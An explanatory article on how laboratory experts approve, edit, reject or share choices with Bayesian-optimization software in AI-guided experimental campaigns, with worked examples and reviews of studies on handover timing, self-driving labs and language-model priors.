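# Human approval and override of AI-recommended experiments in laboratory campaigns

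## How an AI-guided experimental campaign works

An AI-guided experimental campaign is a series of laboratory experiments in which an algorithm proposes each round based on earlier results. Chemists use these campaigns to raise the yield of a reaction, materials scientists to grow better films, and bioprocess engineers to get more product from cultured cells. The usual method is Bayesian optimization, in which software fits a statistical model to the results so far, then uses the model's predictions and their uncertainty to choose the next experiment. In many laboratories, this choice is a recommendation that a domain expert approves, changes or rejects before the experiment is run.

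King (2026) grades systems from 0 to 5 by how much human intervention they need in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*. At level 2, a system may propose experiments but needs substantial human selection or approval. At level 3, it chooses and runs experiments itself, but people set the question and the range of conditions. A self-driving laboratory, where software chooses the experiments and automated equipment runs them, can work this way. King notes that a laboratory may keep even a highly capable system under close supervision for reasons of safety or law, so a need for human approval does not necessarily mean the system is weak.

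### Setting up the search

Before the first round, someone has to decide what to measure, what to vary and over what range. *A Brief Introduction to Chemical Reaction Optimization* (Taylor, Pomberger and colleagues, 2023) gives yield and purity as typical goals and divides the variables into continuous ones, such as temperature, and categorical ones, such as the solvent. The limits on each variable define the parameter space, which is the set of all experiments the campaign could run. According to *Synergizing chemical and AI communities for advancing laboratories of the future* (2025), a synthetic chemist chooses the initial space using conditions that worked for similar reactions, reasoning about the mechanism, and intuition.

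Taylor and colleagues optimized the reaction of 2,4-difluoronitrobenzene with pyrrolidine in a flow reactor. They varied temperature (30 to 70 °C), residence time (0.5 to 3.5 minutes) and the amount of pyrrolidine (2 to 10 equivalents). They planned all 17 experiments before running the first and reached a yield of 93% at higher temperature, longer residence time and a larger excess of pyrrolidine. The same conditions also produced the most impurity.

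Many chemists would instead have changed one factor at a time, finding the best amount of pyrrolidine at a fixed temperature and then the best temperature at that amount. Taylor and colleagues call this inefficient and often inaccurate because the factors interact. The best temperature at 4 equivalents of pyrrolidine may differ from the best at 8, and chemists following this procedure never go back to check.

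Bayesian optimization avoids that problem and doesn't need the advance plan, so every result can redirect the search. It can work with very few experiments. *Bayesian Optimization in Bioprocess Engineering* (Gisperg, Klausser and colleagues, 2025) describes a real purification campaign that raised the recovery of monocytes, a type of white blood cell, from 46% to 82% in 10 runs.

The pyrrolidine reaction makes a convenient example of how one round works. Suppose a chemist has run a handful of initial experiments and the best has given a yield of 80%. (The ranges and the 93% above are real. The predictions that follow are invented, to keep the arithmetic simple.)

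### The surrogate model

The surrogate model predicts the results of experiments that no one has run yet. The most common kind is a Gaussian process. Wakabayashi and Otsuka (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories*, explain it as a probability distribution over possible functions, whereas ordinary curve-fitting gives a single curve. Before there are any data, many different functions relating experimental conditions to yield are possible. Each result makes the functions that miss it by a wide margin improbable. The remaining functions give similar predictions near a measured point, so the uncertainty there is small. It is large far from any measurement, where their predictions still vary widely.

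The kernel is a formula for how strongly the results from two sets of conditions should resemble each other. It is usually based on the assumption that similar conditions give similar results, so a run at 50 °C provides a lot of information about 52 °C and much less about 70 °C.

For any candidate experiment the model returns two numbers: a mean μ, which is the prediction, and a standard deviation σ, which is the uncertainty. Say the chemist's campaign has three candidates in play:

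- A sits right beside the best run so far. The model predicts a yield of 82%, with a standard deviation of 2.
- B sits at the hot, slow, pyrrolidine-rich end of the space, where the chemist has run nothing. The model predicts 70%, with a standard deviation of 12.
- C lies in between, at 78% with a standard deviation of 6.

B's predicted value of 70 may be unreliable. Where there are no data nearby, a Gaussian process's prediction moves back towards the prior mean, a baseline that the user or software set beforehand, so the 70 reflects that baseline more than any evidence about hot reactions. The standard deviations may be unreliable too. Gisperg and colleagues warn that the reliability of such estimates depends heavily on modelling choices, and Wakabayashi and Otsuka add that with small datasets the uncertainty can be too large or too small.

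### Scoring the candidates

An acquisition function, usually one of two formulas, turns each pair of numbers into a single score for how worthwhile the experiment is. It has to balance refining conditions already known to work (exploitation) against trying conditions about which little is known (exploration).

Expected improvement is the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best result so far, counting every outcome that falls short as zero. For a Gaussian process, Gisperg and colleagues give it as

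EI = (μ − y_best) Φ(Z) + σ φ(Z), where Z = (μ − y_best) / σ

Here y_best is the best result so far, Φ(Z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below Z, and φ(Z) is the height of the standard bell curve at Z. The first term rewards a high prediction and the second rewards uncertainty. For candidate A, Z is (82 − 80)/2 = 1, so Φ(Z) is 0.841 and φ(Z) is 0.242. The score is 2 × 0.841 + 2 × 0.242, or about 2.17 percentage points of yield.

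The upper confidence bound is simpler. It is an optimistic estimate, the prediction plus some multiple of the uncertainty:

UCB = μ + β σ

The multiplier β sets how much the campaign explores. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (Yu, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for laboratory scientists, uses β = 2 in its sample code.

| Candidate | Prediction | Standard deviation | Chance of beating 80% | Expected improvement | Upper confidence bound (β = 2) |
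|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 2 | 84% | 2.17 | 86 |
| B | 70 | 12 | 20% | 1.36 | 94 |
| C | 78 | 6 | 37% | 1.53 | 90 |

Expected improvement ranks the candidates A, C, B, and the upper confidence bound ranks them in reverse. Both rankings are correct because the formulas measure different things. A will probably beat 80%, but not by much, and on these numbers its chance of passing 90% is about 1 in 30,000. B will probably fall short of 80%, but it has roughly a 1 in 20 chance of passing 90%. Expected improvement multiplies gains by their probability, so A ranks first for its small but likely gain. The upper confidence bound scores candidates only on how good their results could plausibly be, so B ranks first.

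The choice of β matters as much as the choice of formula. The upper confidence bound ranks A first when β is below 1, C first when β is between 1 and about 1.33, and B first above that. *Diagnosing and fixing common problems in Bayesian optimization for molecule design* (2024) notes that expected improvement tends towards exploitation and that the upper confidence bound explores more as β grows, and it warns against choosing an acquisition function arbitrarily. When the algorithm recommends B to the expert at the bench, the recommendation therefore depends partly on the chemistry and partly on a β value that someone may have set months earlier.

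### Why the highest prediction is a poor rule

Because the campaign's goal is a high yield, a chemist may well choose by the predictions in the table and approve A. Suppose A then yields 82%. The software adds this result to the data and refits the model. The uncertainty at A is now close to zero, while the predictions for B and C, which are further away, barely change and are treated here as unchanged. The best yield so far rises to 82%, so expected improvement falls to 0.91 for C and 1.00 for B, which now scores higher than C on both formulas.

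Another untested candidate, next to A, has a predicted yield of 82% with a standard deviation of 1. Its prediction is the highest, but its expected improvement is only 0.40. A chemist who chooses by predicted yield approves it, and then approves its neighbour. As long as the yields in that region stay around 82%, the chemist tests neither B nor C. In the real reaction, the 93% yield lay in B's direction.

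Always choosing the experiment with the highest predicted result is called greedy optimization. *Citrine Informatics* (2026), a description of a commercial platform for materials development, equates it with an upper confidence bound whose exploration weight, β, is zero. An expert who approves experiments this way in effect sets β to zero, whatever value the software's designers chose. Greedy optimization is appropriate when the next run is the last and only its yield matters, because no later run can use what exploration would reveal.

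Regret, the standard measure of what such a search loses, is the gap between the results obtained and the best result possible. If the best possible yield is 93%, an experiment that gives 82% has a regret of 11 points, and ten like it have a cumulative regret of 110 points. Yu and colleagues set out a well-known theorem for campaigns that always run the candidate with the highest upper confidence bound. If the reaction meets mild conditions and β is large enough, average regret per experiment shrinks towards zero as the campaign goes on. The theorem does not cover a campaign in which an expert keeps replacing that candidate with the one that has the highest predicted result.

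Software can also get stuck without human help. On a test function with several peaks, Wakabayashi and Otsuka show that expected improvement keeps proposing points near a lesser peak and leaves the region of the true optimum unexplored. One remedy is to change the prior mean, the model's baseline prediction. In the chemist's example, raising the baseline so that the model predicts 76 for B instead of 70 increases B's expected improvement from 1.36 to 3.05. This is well above A's, which barely changes because A has data close by. A group growing thin films of strontium titanate set the baseline in every round to a random value between the lowest and highest results so far, and produced high-quality films of the right composition after 44 growth runs.

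### What the expert can do with a proposal

Yu and colleagues give pseudocode for a campaign with an expert in the loop. In words, it runs as follows:

1. Run some initial experiments, which people may choose, and record the results.
2. Fit the surrogate model to all the results so far and build the acquisition function from it.
3. If the round needs human intervention, show the expert a shortlist, for example the candidates with the highest scores. The expert selects one, or rejects them all and suggests an alternative.
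4. If the round does not need intervention, take the candidate with the highest score.
5. Run the experiment and add its result to the data.
6. Go back to step 2 until a stopping rule applies, then recommend the best conditions.

Step 3 does not specify which rounds need intervention. Yu and colleagues offer three possibilities: every round, only rounds when the model is very uncertain, or only rounds when the acquisition function is so flat that several candidates look equally plausible. In the first round of the example, B and C differ by 0.17 percentage points in expected improvement, which is a weak reason to prefer either.

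In step 5, only experiments that someone ran enter the data. The data contain no record of a rejected candidate, so the software may propose it again in the next round.

The sample code is also narrower than the pseudocode. In each of 30 rounds, it prints five candidates and prompts the user for the number of one of them. It repeats the prompt after any other entry, so a chemist who thinks all five are bad cannot reject them. Laboratories that build on a script like this should probably first decide which of the following actions they want to allow.

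Approval is the simplest option, since the chemist runs A unchanged. Choosing among several candidates gives the expert more to do. In *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development*, Stricker, Helleckes and colleagues (2026) plot candidates by predicted result and uncertainty and let the expert set a minimum for each. In the example, a minimum predicted yield of 75% would remove B and a minimum standard deviation of 3 would remove A, leaving C. They tested the method on a simulated culture of hamster ovary cells with eight variables. It beat ordinary Bayesian optimization when the expert had perfect domain knowledge, which no real expert has, and they say they did not design it to win such comparisons.

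An expert can also edit a proposal. If B calls for 70 °C and the chemist expects too much impurity at that temperature, 60 °C may be a reasonable compromise. The displayed prediction of 70 ± 12 applies to the original conditions, so the edited experiment needs a new one. The chemist can also replace the proposal with a different experiment, perhaps one using a solvent that was never in the parameter space. In that case, the model has no variable for recording the change. If the chemist rejects the proposal without replacing it, either the next candidate moves up or the reactor stands idle.

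Any of these departures from the recommendation is an override. Good reasons to override tend to involve information the model doesn't have. Stricker and colleagues mention ease of manufacture, feasibility at larger scale, safety and regulatory concerns as considerations that are hard to encode. In the pyrrolidine reaction, a campaign that maximizes yield alone will move toward the conditions that also produce the most impurity, unless someone who has to purify the product objects.

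Finally, the expert can stop the campaign. Most campaigns end after a fixed number of experiments. Yu and colleagues list other rules, which end a campaign when recent results have stopped improving, when the model is confident enough, or when the best acquisition score falls below a threshold. The expert may have reasons to stop that these rules do not cover, for example that a yield of 82% is enough for the project, or that a stock solution has degraded and spoiled the last several results.

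### Two opposite errors

The expert can err by accepting bad advice or rejecting good advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, even when it is wrong. Rubber-stamping is formal approval with little or no examination. It may come from automation bias or from having too many proposals to review in the time available. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment.

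A poor result does not prove that the advice was bad. In the example, the model gives B an 80% chance of falling short of the current best, but running B may still be the right decision. Similarly, if a chemist rejects B and later hears that another group got 66% with it, the chemist has learned very little about whether the rejection was wise.

Simulations by Yu and colleagues show that the same method can recommend experiments well on one task and poorly on another. They ran a plain version of Bayesian optimization for 200 experiments on each of several tasks, using a model fitted to existing data in place of the laboratory, and averaged the results over 16 repetitions. On a Buchwald–Hartwig reaction, a common way of joining carbon to nitrogen, the method finished with a regret of about 25, against 47 for choosing experiments at random. An expert who kept overruling it with guesses would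 have lost much of that advantage. On a catalyst for splitting water, the method finished at an overpotential of about 252 millivolts (lower is better), while random choice reached 245, so approving every proposal would have been slightly worse than choosing at random. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the method's surrogate model, which could not represent the jumps in performance between one metal or support material and another, making its uncertainty estimates inaccurate. A more elaborate version of the software reached 219 millivolts on the same task.

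Approving a bad experiment and rejecting a good one both do more harm when experiments are slow. If an experiment takes a minute, a bad approval wastes a minute, and the model uses the result in making its next proposal. If the expert wrongly rejects a good candidate, the model will probably propose it again within the hour. If an experiment takes a week and the project has 20 weeks, one bad approval uses up 5% of the campaign, and a good candidate rejected in week 15 may not reappear before the project ends. Yu and colleagues estimate that a typical round in materials research takes days to weeks and costs hundreds to thousands of dollars.

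Running experiments in batches makes each decision matter even more. *Synergizing chemical and AI communities for advancing laboratories of the future* describes a reaction-optimization game that imitates a real laboratory's budget, with five experiments per "workday" and 20 workdays. The model gets no new data until the day's results are in, so one careless approval can cover all five experiments.

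Human review takes up a smaller share of the total time as experiments get longer. *La Agente 'Optima* (2026) cites a catalysis campaign in which human reasoning took 34.7 person-hours over 160 experiments, or about 13 minutes each, compared with about one hour of reasoning by an AI agent at twice the throughput. Adding 13 minutes would barely lengthen a week-long experiment but would make a one-minute experiment take fourteen times as long.

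## Dividing the choices between expert and algorithm

In the arrangements described so far, the algorithm proposes every experiment and the expert accepts or overrides it. A laboratory can divide the choices in other ways. The expert can choose the early experiments and leave the rest to the algorithm. The two can each choose part of every batch, which is the set of experiments run together in one round. Or the expert can adjust the goals, ranges and settings that the algorithm works with, instead of judging individual experiments.

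### The expert starts and the algorithm finishes

Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023), in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, turned the development of a chip-making process into a game that engineers and algorithms could both play. Players had to etch a deep, narrow hole in a film of silicon dioxide with a plasma, an ionized gas. A recipe set 11 parameters, including pressure, power, gas flows and wafer temperature. Players submitted recipes to a simulator and got back six measurements of the hole and a picture of its cross-section. To win, they had to bring all six measurements within tight limits at the lowest cost. Each recipe cost $1,000 for the wafer and the measurements, and each batch cost another $1,000 for running the equipment. These charges were virtual but based on estimates of real costs. Only about 1 random recipe in 33,000 met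 the target.

Six process engineers with PhDs played. Three were senior, with more than seven years of experience, and three were junior, with less than one. They ran four recipes at a time on average and nearly always changed only one or two parameters. All of them improved quickly at first and then slowed as they struggled to get every measurement right at once. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior ones for the same progress. The best of them reached the target for $105,000, which became the benchmark.

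Three Bayesian optimization programs, with no prior knowledge of etching, then did 100 runs each. Each run began with 32 recipes scattered across the whole parameter space, and the program then chose one recipe at a time. The researchers stopped any run that reached $105,000 without success. Only 13 of the 300 runs beat the engineer, and 11 of those came from the program that used a Gaussian process. The researchers let one run of one of the other programs continue past the limit, and it met the target at $739,000.

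The researchers then combined the engineer and the algorithm. They chose five points in the winning engineer's record, labelled A to E, as possible handovers, where the algorithm would take over from the engineer. Instead of the random start, the algorithm received the engineer's results up to that point, along with narrower parameter ranges that the engineer had set. It then chose every remaining recipe, and the engineer could not override its choices. The total cost included what the engineer had spent before the handover.

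At point A, the earliest, the combination beat the engineer in 20%, 43% and 42% of runs, depending on the program. A laboratory that handed over at that point would more likely have lost money than saved it. All three programs did best at point C, where the median total for the Gaussian process program was $52,000, just under half of what the engineer had spent alone. Costs rose again when the handover came after point C.

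### Why the timing matters

Plotted against the amount of expert data, the total cost forms a V. If the expert spends h dollars before the handover and the algorithm then spends A(h), the total is

T(h) = h + A(h)

Delaying the handover to the algorithm lowers the total cost only while each extra dollar spent on expert data cuts the algorithm's remaining cost by more than a dollar. In an invented example, spending another $10,000 on the engineer's recipes cuts the algorithm's remaining cost from $60,000 to $35,000, so the total falls by $15,000. If the next $10,000 cuts it only from $35,000 to $30,000, the total rises by $5,000, and the engineer should have stopped before spending it.

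Early in the game, the algorithm doesn't have to search the whole space because it can use the engineer's knowledge, so A(h) falls steeply. Close to the target, the engineer's recipes cost the same but help less. Kanarik and colleagues attribute this to the engineer's intuition losing its value near the target, where the algorithm makes better choices with the same money.

The $52,000 figure comes from only one engineer's record of one game. The simulator left out most of the variation between wafers, instruments and machines that a real process engineer has to deal with. The researchers found V-shaped curves with other engineers too, but the savings depended on which engineer was paired with which program.

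The unaided programs were also at a disadvantage because they ran one recipe per batch. Each recipe after the initial 32 cost them $2,000, while an engineer running four at a time paid $1,250 per recipe. The handover gave the programs the engineer's narrower ranges as well as data. Those ranges alone raised the chance that a random recipe would meet the target ninetyfold, from 0.003% to 0.27%. A laboratory that wants some of the benefit without a formal handover could probably start by asking its expert to narrow the ranges.

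The researchers identified point C only afterwards, by running 100 campaigns from each of five starting points. This is the most serious problem for anyone copying the method, because a laboratory running one campaign can't produce such a curve. Kanarik and colleagues say that how to find the handover point in advance is an open question. They expect the point to shift with noise, equipment drift, batch size, costs and how tight the target is. With a looser target, the penalty for a late handover might disappear. If a process only needs retuning, almost any delay before the handover might be too long.

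The rising side of the V overlapped with the stage when the engineers' progress slowed, so a plausible rule is to hand over to the algorithm when the expert's results stop improving quickly. Nobody in the study tested that rule, and an expert needs several disappointing experiments to tell a real slowdown from bad luck.

The handover also has to be complete. After taking over, the programs changed many parameters at once without explanation, and tried recipes that looked like steps backwards. Kanarik and colleagues warn that engineers would have to resist stepping in. If a laboratory hands over at point C but still lets its engineer reject odd-looking recipes, it has no particular reason to expect the $52,000 result.

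### The algorithm starts and the engineer finishes

*Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Leeftink, Doll and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the opposite order, with the algorithm first and the expert second, on real production wafers. Laser dicing cuts a wafer into separate chips. The process had 11 parameters across three laser passes, and it had to be fast without chipping, cracking or weakening the chips. Bayesian optimization searched for about three weeks, roughly as long as an engineer usually takes. A process engineer then spent one round refining the settings that the final model recommended.

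| Who chose the settings | Wafers per hour | Cutting lines with chipping | Strength, front / back (MPa) | Met all requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings from a database | 3.70 | 50% | 496 / 397 | No |
| Engineer, starting from the database | 3.01 | 1% | 443 / 419 | Yes |
| Algorithm | 3.25 | 10% | 475 / 424 | Yes |
| Algorithm, then engineer | 4.03 | 5% | 444 / 388 | Yes |

The combination was 34% faster than the engineer alone. The algorithm had found laser settings that contradicted the engineers' rules of thumb, which may be why its result was a better starting point than the database. The size of the gain is uncertain, though, because the researchers tested each configuration on a single new wafer and the engineer did only one round of refinement. The algorithm also depended on earlier expert input, since experts had decided how to weigh speed, strength and cut quality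 in a single score.

The two studies needn't conflict, because whether the expert or the algorithm should finish probably depends on what is left to do. In the etching game, the hard part at the end was meeting six tight requirements at once, and the engineers were slow at that. In the dicing study, the algorithm had already met every requirement, and the engineer only had to increase the speed while still meeting them.

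### A choice each in every batch

*BO-Muse* (Gupta, Shilton and colleagues, 2023) avoids the handover problem by giving the expert and the algorithm one experiment each in every batch. The expert chooses freely, and the algorithm chooses the candidate with the highest upper confidence bound. The laboratory runs both experiments and gives the results to the expert and the algorithm before the next batch. In the pyrrolidine example, a chemist who preferred candidate A could run it while the algorithm ran B, and neither choice would need approval.

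This guarantees the expert a say in which experiments are run. Some other methods blend the expert's beliefs into the acquisition function. *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems* (2024) points out that these methods may never run the experiments the expert has in mind.

The algorithm in BO-Muse is meant to explore. Gupta and colleagues cite evidence that people lean heavily towards exploitation and argue that specialists do so even more. They therefore give uncertainty about 2.6 times the weight it has in the standard theory. They call one step in deriving this number somewhat arbitrary.

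Their mathematical analysis assumes that the expert has a mental model of the experiment, that this model is wrong at first but improves with results, and that the expert chooses experiments roughly by an upper confidence bound rule, perhaps with very little exploration. It also assumes that the expert starts out better informed than the algorithm. These assumptions are hard to check for a particular chemist.

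Even without those assumptions, and even if the expert chooses arbitrarily or sabotages the campaign, the method is proven to keep the same long-run rate of improvement as ordinary Bayesian optimization, apart from constant factors. This no-harm guarantee holds because the algorithm still makes its own choice in every batch and, under the theory's conditions, extra data cannot make its model worse. In a short campaign, the loss can still be large. With a budget of 20 experiments, a useless expert uses up 10.

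The theorem doesn't quite support the abstract's stronger claim that the team converges faster than either the algorithm or the human alone. Its upper limit on the team's regret is a kind of average of two limits, one based on the algorithm's knowledge and one on the expert's, so it cannot be lower than the smaller of the two. If the expert knows more, the theorem gives good reason to expect the team to do better than the algorithm alone, but it doesn't prove that the team will do better than the expert. More exploration by the algorithm can move the average closer to the better limit, but Gupta and colleagues note that the advantage may then appear only after very many batches.

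The evidence from human participants is limited. Eight postdocs and postgraduate students, four working with BO-Muse and four alone, tuned two settings in each of two machine-learning programs. Each had three random starting points and 30 further rounds. The BO-Muse group got lower average error on both programs. The task was done on a computer and had two variables that participants could see on a plot, so it was much simpler than most laboratory campaigns.

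Gupta and colleagues also worked with a leading expert on protecting spacecraft from debris. For the first eight batches, the expert seemed to ignore the algorithm's designs and kept refining familiar ones. After that, the expert began borrowing from the algorithm's earlier suggestions and produced the best shield of the campaign, an unusual design with a polymer outer layer against a metal backing. The result is encouraging for this kind of partnership, but it involved one expert and no comparison, and the researchers present it as a demonstration rather than an evaluation.

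### Supervising from outside the loop

People can't practically approve or choose each experiment when a laboratory runs thousands of them. Snapp and Brown's *Driving school for self-driving labs* (2023) draws on a two-year campaign of more than 25,000 experiments, in which their automated system made and tested 3D-printed structures. Reviewing them all at 13 minutes each, the human thinking time per experiment in the catalysis campaign mentioned earlier, would have taken more than 5,400 hours.

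Snapp and Brown instead keep the person outside the loop. The system never waits for approval, and the researcher checks on it from time to time and changes its settings. They compare this to driving, with six "knobs" to turn and four "gauges" to watch. The knobs are the parameter ranges, the measure of performance, the surrogate model, the acquisition function, the procedure for finding its maximum, and the data used to fit the model.

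Each gauge is a plot that helps the researcher set one or more of the knobs. The simplest plots the results against each parameter. If the best yields of the pyrrolidine reaction kept occurring at 70 °C, the top of its temperature range, the chemist should consider raising the limit. A second plot compares predicted with measured results. When the two barely agree, exploitation will probably fail because the model can't reliably predict which conditions are good, so the researcher should increase exploration. The third shows how far each new experiment's conditions are from those already tried, and therefore whether the algorithm is exploring. The fourth shows the full spread of results on two measures and helps the researcher judge whether the campaign is pursuing the right goal.

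These plots can lead to decisions that no one would reach by approving experiments individually. In the printing campaign, a model fitted to 13,250 results predicted the best structures badly because it smoothed out the narrow peak where they lay. A model fitted to only the 4,060 results near the peak did better, but with just 410 results the predictions got worse again. An expert reviewing proposals one at a time might have rejected many without noticing that the model needed different data.

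Snapp and Brown base their rules of thumb on their own experience and report no controlled test of whether a trained "driver" gets better results. The arrangement also cannot prevent an individual wasteful or dangerous experiment unless the parameter ranges exclude it.

An expert who changes the goal from outside the loop still has to test what the model then recommends. In *The future of self-driving laboratories*, Hysmith, Foadian and colleagues (2024) describe the design of the reward function, the numerical definition of success, as a crucial part of planning automated research. In the dicing study, Leeftink and colleagues changed the weights in their score after the search had ended and asked the model for new settings without running more experiments. Settings meant to favour speed were slightly faster than the original recommendation, at 3.34 wafers per hour, but cracked 16% of chip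 corners and failed the requirements. Settings meant to favour strength gave chips that measured slightly weaker on average.

### Language models as a source of starting knowledge

Kanarik's engineers had an early advantage because the programs began with no knowledge of etching. Kanarik and colleagues noted that giving the algorithm good prior knowledge could compete with their method. Large language models, trained on much of the published literature, are now an obvious source of that knowledge.

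Cissé, Evangelopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Based Bayesian Optimization Research Assistant (BORA)*, built a system in which a language model takes roughly the place of the expert. The user writes a description of the experiment, and the language model proposes the first five points. Ordinary Bayesian optimization then takes over until progress stalls. What happens next depends on the surrogate model's average uncertainty:

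- If it is above half of the highest uncertainty seen so far, the language model proposes new experiments itself.
- If it is between 30% and 50%, the language model picks two from five candidates that Bayesian optimization has generated.
- If it is below 30%, Bayesian optimization continues alone.

BORA keeps a running score of how well the language model's recent suggestions have done, and uses it to set how long a stall must last before consulting the model again. This gives BORA an explicit rule for the problem that Kanarik and colleagues left open, and the rule can pass control in either direction. But the 30% and 50% thresholds come from tuning on test problems, and nobody has shown that they suit a human expert.

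Cissé and colleagues compared BORA, running on GPT-4o-mini (a small and cheap model even then), with other methods on six tasks, with 105 experiments per run. The tasks used mathematical functions, simulations and existing data, not new laboratory work. On a 10-variable hydrogen-production problem, BORA's cumulative regret was 47% lower than that of ColaBO, a method that starts from an expert's fixed belief about where the best conditions lie. BORA beat ColaBO on five of the six tasks, but this result was not statistically significant.

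These results are weak evidence about human experts, because Cissé and colleagues had the same language model write the "expert" beliefs for the competing methods to avoid recruiting people for every run. The exception was the HypBO method on the hydrogen task, which received what chemists had known before the original experiment. The researchers state that their results don't show that language models are smarter than domain experts. BORA could also update its hypotheses as data came in, while the beliefs given to the competing methods were fixed.

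MacKnight, Regio and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers*, removed the statistical model and let language models choose each experiment from the description and the results so far. They used reaction datasets in which chemists had already measured the available combinations. On five of these, the leading language models matched or beat Bayesian optimization, especially where fewer than 5% of the conditions worked well. The models chose only from listed options, such as ligands or solvents. MacKnight and colleagues recommend Bayesian optimization for continuous parameters and unfamiliar chemistry. The etching game is closer to the continuous case, since it involves pressures, powers and gas flows.

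A broader test from September 2026 was less favourable. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on seven datasets covering reactions, proteins, catalysts and other materials. To measure the value of prior knowledge, they gave the models either the full chemical description or a disguised version of the same problem, with names such as "Lamborghini" and "birch" in place of the real options. The knowledge was worth about one batch of experiments in a ten-batch campaign, but the 95% interval ran from −0.21 to 2.58 batches, so the average benefit may have been zero. No setup clearly beat the best statistical method across all the datasets, although language models won on two of them.

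The models' knowledge was sometimes harmful. In one reaction, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 consistently avoided the ligand that gave the best result. Human experts have blind spots too, so a laboratory that replaces its expert's first choices with a language model's may only be exchanging one set of blind spots for another.

Akke and colleagues also found that the models explored poorly. The models' written reasoning mentioned exploration in 92% of cases, yet they kept choosing experiments close to those already tried. Telling them to explore made no difference. They explored better when given a statistical tool that estimated uncertainty, and better still when past results were hidden so that they had to rely on the tool, although this did not reliably improve the final results. MacKnight and colleagues, by contrast, had reported that language models explore more widely than Bayesian optimization.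 The findings may differ partly because MacKnight and colleagues measured how evenly a model used the options for each parameter. A model can use many solvents and ligands while changing only one parameter at a time from an experiment it has already seen.

If language models know useful things but explore badly, it makes sense to use them at the start and leave most of the later search to a statistical model. Two papers from August 2026 support this. In *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026), using a language model to inform the start of the search and a surrogate model to refine it gave fast early progress on reaction yields without a worse final result. In *Synthesizing like a chemist* (2026), a language model summarized the literature on making a material and used it to guide the first experiments. That campaign did better than one with the same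 number of samples that began with evenly spread experiments. The language model's influence still needs limits. In *LABO* (2026), when the system relied too heavily on a language model's predictions, wrong predictions misled the search.

This weakens the case for having an expert choose the first experiments. In 2023, an experienced engineer easily beat an algorithm with no prior knowledge. A laboratory can now start with a language model's suggestions at very little cost, so its expert has to improve on those. The expert's remaining advantage may be small for a common reaction with a large literature. It is probably larger where the relevant knowledge is unpublished, such as how a particular reactor behaves or why last year's attempts failed.

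None of these studies compares a human expert with a language model at starting a campaign that the same algorithm then finishes. MacKnight and colleagues noted in 2025 that direct comparisons with human experts were scarce, and they released a website, Iron Mind, where people, algorithms and language models can run the same campaigns. The newer software method in *HapBO* (2026) would also make the comparison easy to set up, because it turns a plain-language description of where good conditions are likely to be into a prior for the search. Either an expert or a language model can write the description, so a laboratory could run the same campaign from each version and compare the costs.

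## Building the shortlist the expert chooses from

The simplest way to build a shortlist, which Yu and colleagues give as an example, is to take the candidates with the highest acquisition scores. These tend to be almost the same experiment, so the expert often has no real choice.

### Why the top candidates look alike

Acquisition scores usually change gradually with the conditions, so an experiment close to the best-scoring one scores almost as well. If software ranked every possible version of the pyrrolidine reaction by expected improvement, candidate A would come first, followed by A at one degree hotter, A with a few seconds less residence time, and so on, with B and C far down the list. Nagaswetha and Pathak (2026), in *Efficient Conditioning*, warn that taking the top few candidates gives nearly identical experiments. A chemist choosing among five of them could make only small changes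 to the conditions, such as a slightly different temperature.

How different two experiments are, as far as the software can tell, depends on the surrogate model's kernel. For two experiments that differ in one variable by a distance d, one common kernel gives a correlation of

ρ = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

Here ℓ is the length scale, which Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe as how far one can move before the response should change substantially. Suppose it is 10 °C for temperature. Two runs 1 °C apart then have a correlation of 0.995, so the second would add almost no information. At 20 °C apart the correlation is 0.14, and the second run is nearly independent of the first. Software usually estimates ℓ from the data. Early in a campaign that estimate may be poor, and a chemist may see that two options the software treats as different are effectively the same experiment.

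### Trading total score against variety

Savage and del Rio Chanona (2023), in *Expert-guided Bayesian Optimisation for Human-in-the-loop Experimental Design of Known Systems*, proposed a way to build variety into the shortlist. They developed it further, and tried it with people, in *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems* (2024). They start from the hypothesis that people are better at choosing between a few distinct options than at setting exact values for every variable. Each round works as follows:

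1. Find the candidate with the highest acquisition score, as in ordinary Bayesian optimization.
2. Search for sets of alternatives to go with it. For a list of four, each set has three alternatives.
3. Judge each set by the sum of its acquisition scores and by the variety of the whole list, including the best-scoring candidate.
4. Discard any set that another set beats on both measures. The sets that remain form a trade-off curve, known as a Pareto front.
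5. Take the set at the knee of the curve, where any further gain in variety starts to cost a lot of score.
6. Show the expert this set together with the best-scoring candidate. The expert picks one experiment to run.

The software measures variety by the determinant of a covariance matrix, a table of how strongly the kernel links each pair of candidates. For two candidates with variances set to 1 and correlation ρ, the determinant is 1 − ρ², which is about 0.01 for runs 1 °C apart and 0.98 for runs 20 °C apart. In a larger set, a single pair of duplicates makes the determinant zero, so the software can't make up for them by adding a very different candidate.

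The following example lists three options that differ only in temperature. The best-scoring candidate is at 50 °C. The acquisition scores are invented, and variety is calculated from the formula above with a length scale of 10 °C.

| Alternatives to 50 °C | Total score of the alternatives | Variety of the list |
|---|---|---|
| 49 and 51 °C | 4.4 | almost 0 |
| 40 and 60 °C | 4.0 | 0.35 |
| 35 and 65 °C | 3.4 | 0.79 |
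| 30 and 70 °C | 1.4 | 0.96 |

Moving from the first row to the third lowers the total score by 1.0 and raises variety from almost nothing to 0.79. Moving on to the fourth row lowers the score by another 2.0 and raises variety by only 0.17. The knee is therefore at 35 and 65 °C, and the chemist chooses between 35, 50 and 65 °C.

Savage and del Rio Chanona keep the best-scoring candidate on the list because a search for variety could otherwise miss it. If the acquisition function has one sharp peak, the search may pick options on either side and leave out the peak itself, which is clearly the experiment to run. Keeping it also lets an expert with no opinion pick the highest-scoring option, which is exactly what the algorithm would have chosen alone.

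### How good the expert has to be

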